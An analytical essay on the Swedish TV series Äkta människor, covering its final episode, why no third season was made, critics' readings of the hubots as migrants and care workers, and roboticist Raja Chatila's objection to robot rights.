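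Mimi's brain is a digital copy running in a manufactured body, so by giving her full rights, the court accepts that a person does not have to be made of flesh. She then differs from a factory-made hubot with the same feelings only in where those feelings came from, which is a poor reason to protect one and scrap the other. The factory-made hubot would still have to get its case before a judge, and until then its owner could have it switched off.

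## How the series ended and how critics read its machine minds

The last episode repeatedly cuts from the courtroom, where Inger argues for Florentine and Mimi, to hubots in uniform on the move and to Bea drawing Roger into her search for the code. The judge accepts two hubots as citizens while others seem to be preparing for a fight.

### The closing minutes

At the start of the episode, a hubot claims that humans lack meaning because they die, and that they lack "the ability to understand what kind of place we live in". The speaker is probably Bea, since Simkl's summary begins with her thoughts about eternal consciousness and a world under hubot rule. She described the same future to Roger in the first season, saying that hubots would be immortal and eventually the only race, and invited him to join them. He now has a hubot lover, which gives him less reason to refuse.

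Inger gives her closing speech about 50 minutes into the hour-long episode. She presents hubots as fallible equals, but the hubots in the intercut scenes do not seem to see themselves that way. The audience therefore has more reason than the judge to believe the expert's warning.

The final episode leaves much unresolved. Bea is free, and it is unclear whether any usable copy of the code survives. Mimi becomes a citizen while still ill with the virus. Nobody has decided who will raise Maryanne, the baby Florentine stole. According to the University of Sydney review, the episode also includes a teaser for a third season.

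### Why there was no third season

Lundström was already writing a third season in April 2013, before the second had aired, but money was the obstacle. In July 2014, Fau (2014) reported in *Human or robot?*, for Agence France-Presse, that production costs were high and Lundström was struggling to find financing. That November, he told the Court Métrange film festival that he had a whole outline and some scripts, but that there was a problem funding the season. He expected a decision within a month and was "not very optimistic". SVT decided not to order the season, and the series' wide foreign sales were evidently not enough to save it.

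The British remake, *Humans*, moved the story to England and focused more on violence, sex and the loss of jobs to machines. AMC and Channel 4 cancelled it after three seasons, according to Den of Geek's *Humans Season 4 Won't Be Happening*, so its story also stopped early.

### Reviews and the complaint about dropped story lines

The most quoted praise for *Äkta människor* dates from 2012, so it covers only the first season. Charlie Jane Anders of the website io9 found it beautiful and "creepy as hell", and The Australian called it the best science fiction on television in a long time.

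The University of Sydney review covers both seasons and calls the series "Superb". The review says that by the end of season 2 the hubots have become much more human and the humans much less so. Florentine does become more human, but Bea shows no sign of softening. The claim about the humans fits the youth wing of the Real Humans better than it fits Roger, who becomes less cruel.

The same review discusses viewers' comments on IMDb, where the series averaged 7.8 from about 7,000 ratings. One viewer who gave it a low score objected to its "lgbt liberalism", and another thought it looked cheap and was badly written. More favourable viewers complained, and the reviewer agrees, that the writers left story lines from the earlier episodes unresolved, forgot them or cut them down to very little. The reviewer compares this with *Carnivàle*, an American HBO drama that also ended after two seasons.

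Cancellation explains only some of the unresolved plots. If Lundström expected ten more episodes, he had good reason to leave Bea's plans open. The handling of Lennart's clone is harder to excuse, because he disappears well before the trial, where his case would have been relevant to whether a copied mind can be a person.

### Hubots as migrants and care workers

Hellstrand and colleagues connect the hubots to Nordic arguments about immigration. They call characters such as Odi and Anita "affective imaginaries", or shared images that carry feelings about a group of people between fiction and political debate. They also use the postcolonial theorist Homi Bhabha's idea of someone who is "almost the same, but not quite". The hubots unsettle people because they are so nearly human, and a stranger who could pass unnoticed is more frightening than one who is easy to spot. Roger's grievances about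 his job and his partner fit the comparison, because people who fear immigrants often make the same accusations.

The reading is most convincing about Anita. She looks East Asian in a mostly white Sweden, does the housework and looks after the children, and has settings for sex work that the Engmans never use. Hellstrand and colleagues compare her to the Asian au pairs whom Nordic families employ and others sexualise. In one scene, teenage boys push her into some bushes and begin to undress her. As Anita, she can only ask them to stop, and she shows no visible distress. Tobias interrupts them, and because the scene follows his point of view, the audience recognises it as an attempted rape largely through the feelings of a white boy who loves her. The series treats Odi's time as a sex worker as comedy, showing him grinning in bondage gear. Both are machines, so the difference in tone must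 come from the kinds of people they resemble.

Care robots and migrants are also linked in practice. Hellstrand and colleagues cite Danish, Norwegian and Swedish government papers that propose both new technology and recruiting immigrants to deal with a shortage of carers.

But the comparison has a serious flaw, because a person who doubts that a household hubot has feelings may be right, while anyone who doubts that migrants do is wrong. If hubots stand for migrants, the story makes a xenophobe's doubts about them seem reasonable. DeFalco also sees the parallel with the refugees then arriving in Europe, and calls the allegory "often muddled". Hellstrand and colleagues concentrate on Odi and Anita, two servants who are easy to sympathise with, rather than Bea, who would have been a harder test.

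### Whether good care has to be human

DeFalco is more interested in whether hubots can look after people well than in whether they are people. The essay starts from the ethics of care, a branch of feminist philosophy that treats dependence on others as a normal part of life and judges conduct by how well people meet each other's needs. DeFalco accepts this but objects that care ethicists usually assume both parties are human. They then argue in a circle by equating real care with human care. DeFalco instead proposes "posthuman care", a view of care that includes people's existing dependence on animals, tools and machines and does not make human care the standard for everything else.

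Lennart's two hubots show why the idea is attractive. Vera is the better carer by any official measure, and she saves his life with CPR after a heart attack. He still prefers Odi, who is faulty but good company. A family might choose Vera for her medical results or Odi because Lennart wants him, but neither choice depends on whether the carer is human.

The example is less favourable to Odi than it first appears, because affection does not make him safe. On their fishing trip he drives recklessly and runs the car off the road, and the police arrest Lennart. The scriptwriters also invented Lennart's pleasure in Odi's company, so it is not evidence of how a lonely man would get on with a real robot.

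DeFalco does not think the series presents a good future. Its hubots take over care work that society already undervalues, and their makers give them the sex, age and manner that people expect of a nurse or a maid. Worn-out hubots travel along a conveyor belt towards a compactor. DeFalco also finds the free hubots disappointing, because they want "freedom, autonomy, independence and power", just as a liberal human would. They could have wanted to cooperate, or to live in a way people had not thought of.

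That criticism is a little unfair to Florentine. She wants a husband and a baby, which means depending on others and having them depend on her. The criticism also leaves out that the hubots want freedom because people own them, and that they would need to be able to leave before they could collaborate.

If hubots have minds, good care for Lennart could be bad for Odi, who cannot resign and whom the family would scrap for doing the job badly. If Odi has no mind, his care may still do Lennart good, but it shows only that useful companionship does not require a mind. DeFalco's argument about care can succeed even if it remains unclear what a hubot is.

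### An offer that some hubots may not want

The ending can also be read less comfortably, as Swedish society offering to include beings who may not want to join it. The offer begins in the third episode of the first season, when Inger decides that the family may keep Anita if they treat her like one of them. Nobody may bark orders at her, the children must make their own beds, and she is off duty after nine in the evening. Hans laughs and asks what Anita would get out of that. Inger doesn't know, but says it is a matter of dignity.

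Inger Engman's rules for how her family treats Anita are decent, but they are mostly for the family's sake. She does not want her children to grow up giving orders to somebody who looks like a person. Nobody asks Anita what she wants, and as far as the family knows, she has no preferences. Inger's closing speech in court offers hubots the same kind of decency on a larger scale.

To be included, the hubots also have to share the tolerant values of the people who hide them, much as Nordic countries expect newcomers to accept gay people. When Flash insults Eva in the first season for being married to a woman, Niska makes Flash apologise. By the second season Bea does not want to belong to human society on any terms, and legal equality might not satisfy Rick either.

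This reading explains the intercutting better than any account that treats the verdict as a happy ending. But it wrongly treats Bea and Rick as typical hubots. Florentine wants exactly what the court offers, Mimi has a job and a human family, and Gordon once wanted to join a church. The free hubots disagree about how to live, as one would expect of beings with wills of their own.

Rick also has an obvious reason to be hostile, since customers at Hub Battle Land paid to shoot at hubots. He might have turned out differently if his owners had treated him well. The uprising could be a response to years of cruelty more than a sign that machine minds naturally despise humans. A third season would have had to deal with this, but the series ends with hubots mobilising and does not show what they would do with power. Hostility would not justify denying them rights in any case, because human citizens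 keep their rights even if they dislike their country.

### Chatila's objection to robot rights

Raja Chatila, the roboticist who doubted that any program could produce feelings, directed France's Institute for Intelligent Systems and Robotics. He told CNRS Le Journal that the series "deals with humans through robots" and that its machines were extremely far from reality, or even from any likely future. He regretted that it gave such a negative picture of robotics.

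He said there is no more reason to give rights to robots than to tables or shelves. If an aircraft crashed while landing automatically, he argued, nobody would prosecute the landing system. Investigators would ask whether the manufacturer designed it badly, whether the company that installed it followed the instructions, and whether the pilot was right to switch it on. Responsibility would lie with people or their organisations, and he thought the same should hold for very advanced robots.

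This is sensible advice for a machine like the hubot that supposedly killed Conny's son, since a court that blamed the hubot might let a careless manufacturer escape liability. But Chatila's example is about responsibility, which is separate from rights. A newborn baby has rights but is responsible for nothing. If a hubot could suffer, it might deserve protection from the customers of Hub Battle Land even if its maker remained liable for everything it did. The comparison with shelves works only if hubots feel nothing, which is disputed at the trial.

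Chatila's practical concerns do not depend on that dispute. He belonged to a French commission on the ethics of digital research, which was discussing the risk that people would confuse living and non-living things. He thought users should always know that a robot is an object, because elderly or disabled people in particular could become dependent on it and suffer badly when it broke. In a test flat in Grenoble, elderly people had already begun talking to prototype robots built to close the shutters. He asked whether a robot that washes dishes needs to look human. Rundle (2015), in *The philosophy of Humans*, called the same premise in the remake "asinine from the start", though also of philosophical and political interest.

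Chatila would presumably have told Lennart's family to prevent or at least discourage his friendship with Odi. DeFalco would ask what the family meant to replace it with. Without Odi, Lennart has Vera and a busy daughter, and a warning that Odi is only an object would not make him less lonely.

Chatila was speaking in about 2014, when self-driving cars were still prototypes. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, and AI agents plan and complete long software tasks with little supervision, so machines that make plans and take initiative are no longer hypothetical. This is consistent with his view, since he had said that such behaviour would not be enough to show consciousness, and there is still no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Some lawmakers share his view of rights, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person.

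### What the metaphor leaves out

Lundström's comments support both sides of this argument. He told Fau that the main premise was the question "what is a human being?", and he wondered whether people are "some kind of biological machines". A member of the pro-hubot group says much the same in the series: "You are a biohub. Your brain is a chemical computer." Before season 2 he told Nordisk Film & TV Fond, "We don't take ourselves too seriously when we play with metaphors." But he also described his team as imagining what would happen if somebody invented such machines and began to sell them, which is a question about technology.

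Some viewers took it that way. The Swedish critic Rosemari Södergren told Fau that the series could frighten people because its robots are similar enough to humans to replace them. In *Smart TV*, an airline magazine article, Shine (2014) thought the series explored a growing reliance on devices and asked readers whether they might love their phones. Chatila had already rejected that comparison, saying that people know a phone is inert, whereas the makers of companion robots do everything they can to make them seem alive. CNRS Le Journal's *Real Humans revu par les chercheurs (1)* suggests that hubots are hardly cleverer than C-3PO or HAL 9000, but strike viewers more because they seem closer to the world people already live in.

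Reading hubots as people in disguise assumes that they have inner lives. Unless they do, prejudice against them does not wrong anyone in the way racism does. A story built on that assumption cannot also be evidence that a machine could be conscious. Viewers may finish the series convinced that Mimi feels love, but that conviction comes from Lundström's writing and Lisette Pagler's performance.

The metaphor stops working where hubots can do or suffer things that no human group can. A hubot has an off switch under the arm, and a dead grandfather's personality can return to his family in a new body. An employer can threaten or deceive an au pair, but cannot change what she wants by making her repeat a few phrases, as Bea does to Mimi. These parts of the story are about artificial minds, and they raise problems that human rights law did not have to foresee. Mimi leaves court with the same responsibilities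 as any other citizen, but someone who knows the right phrases could control how she carries them out.
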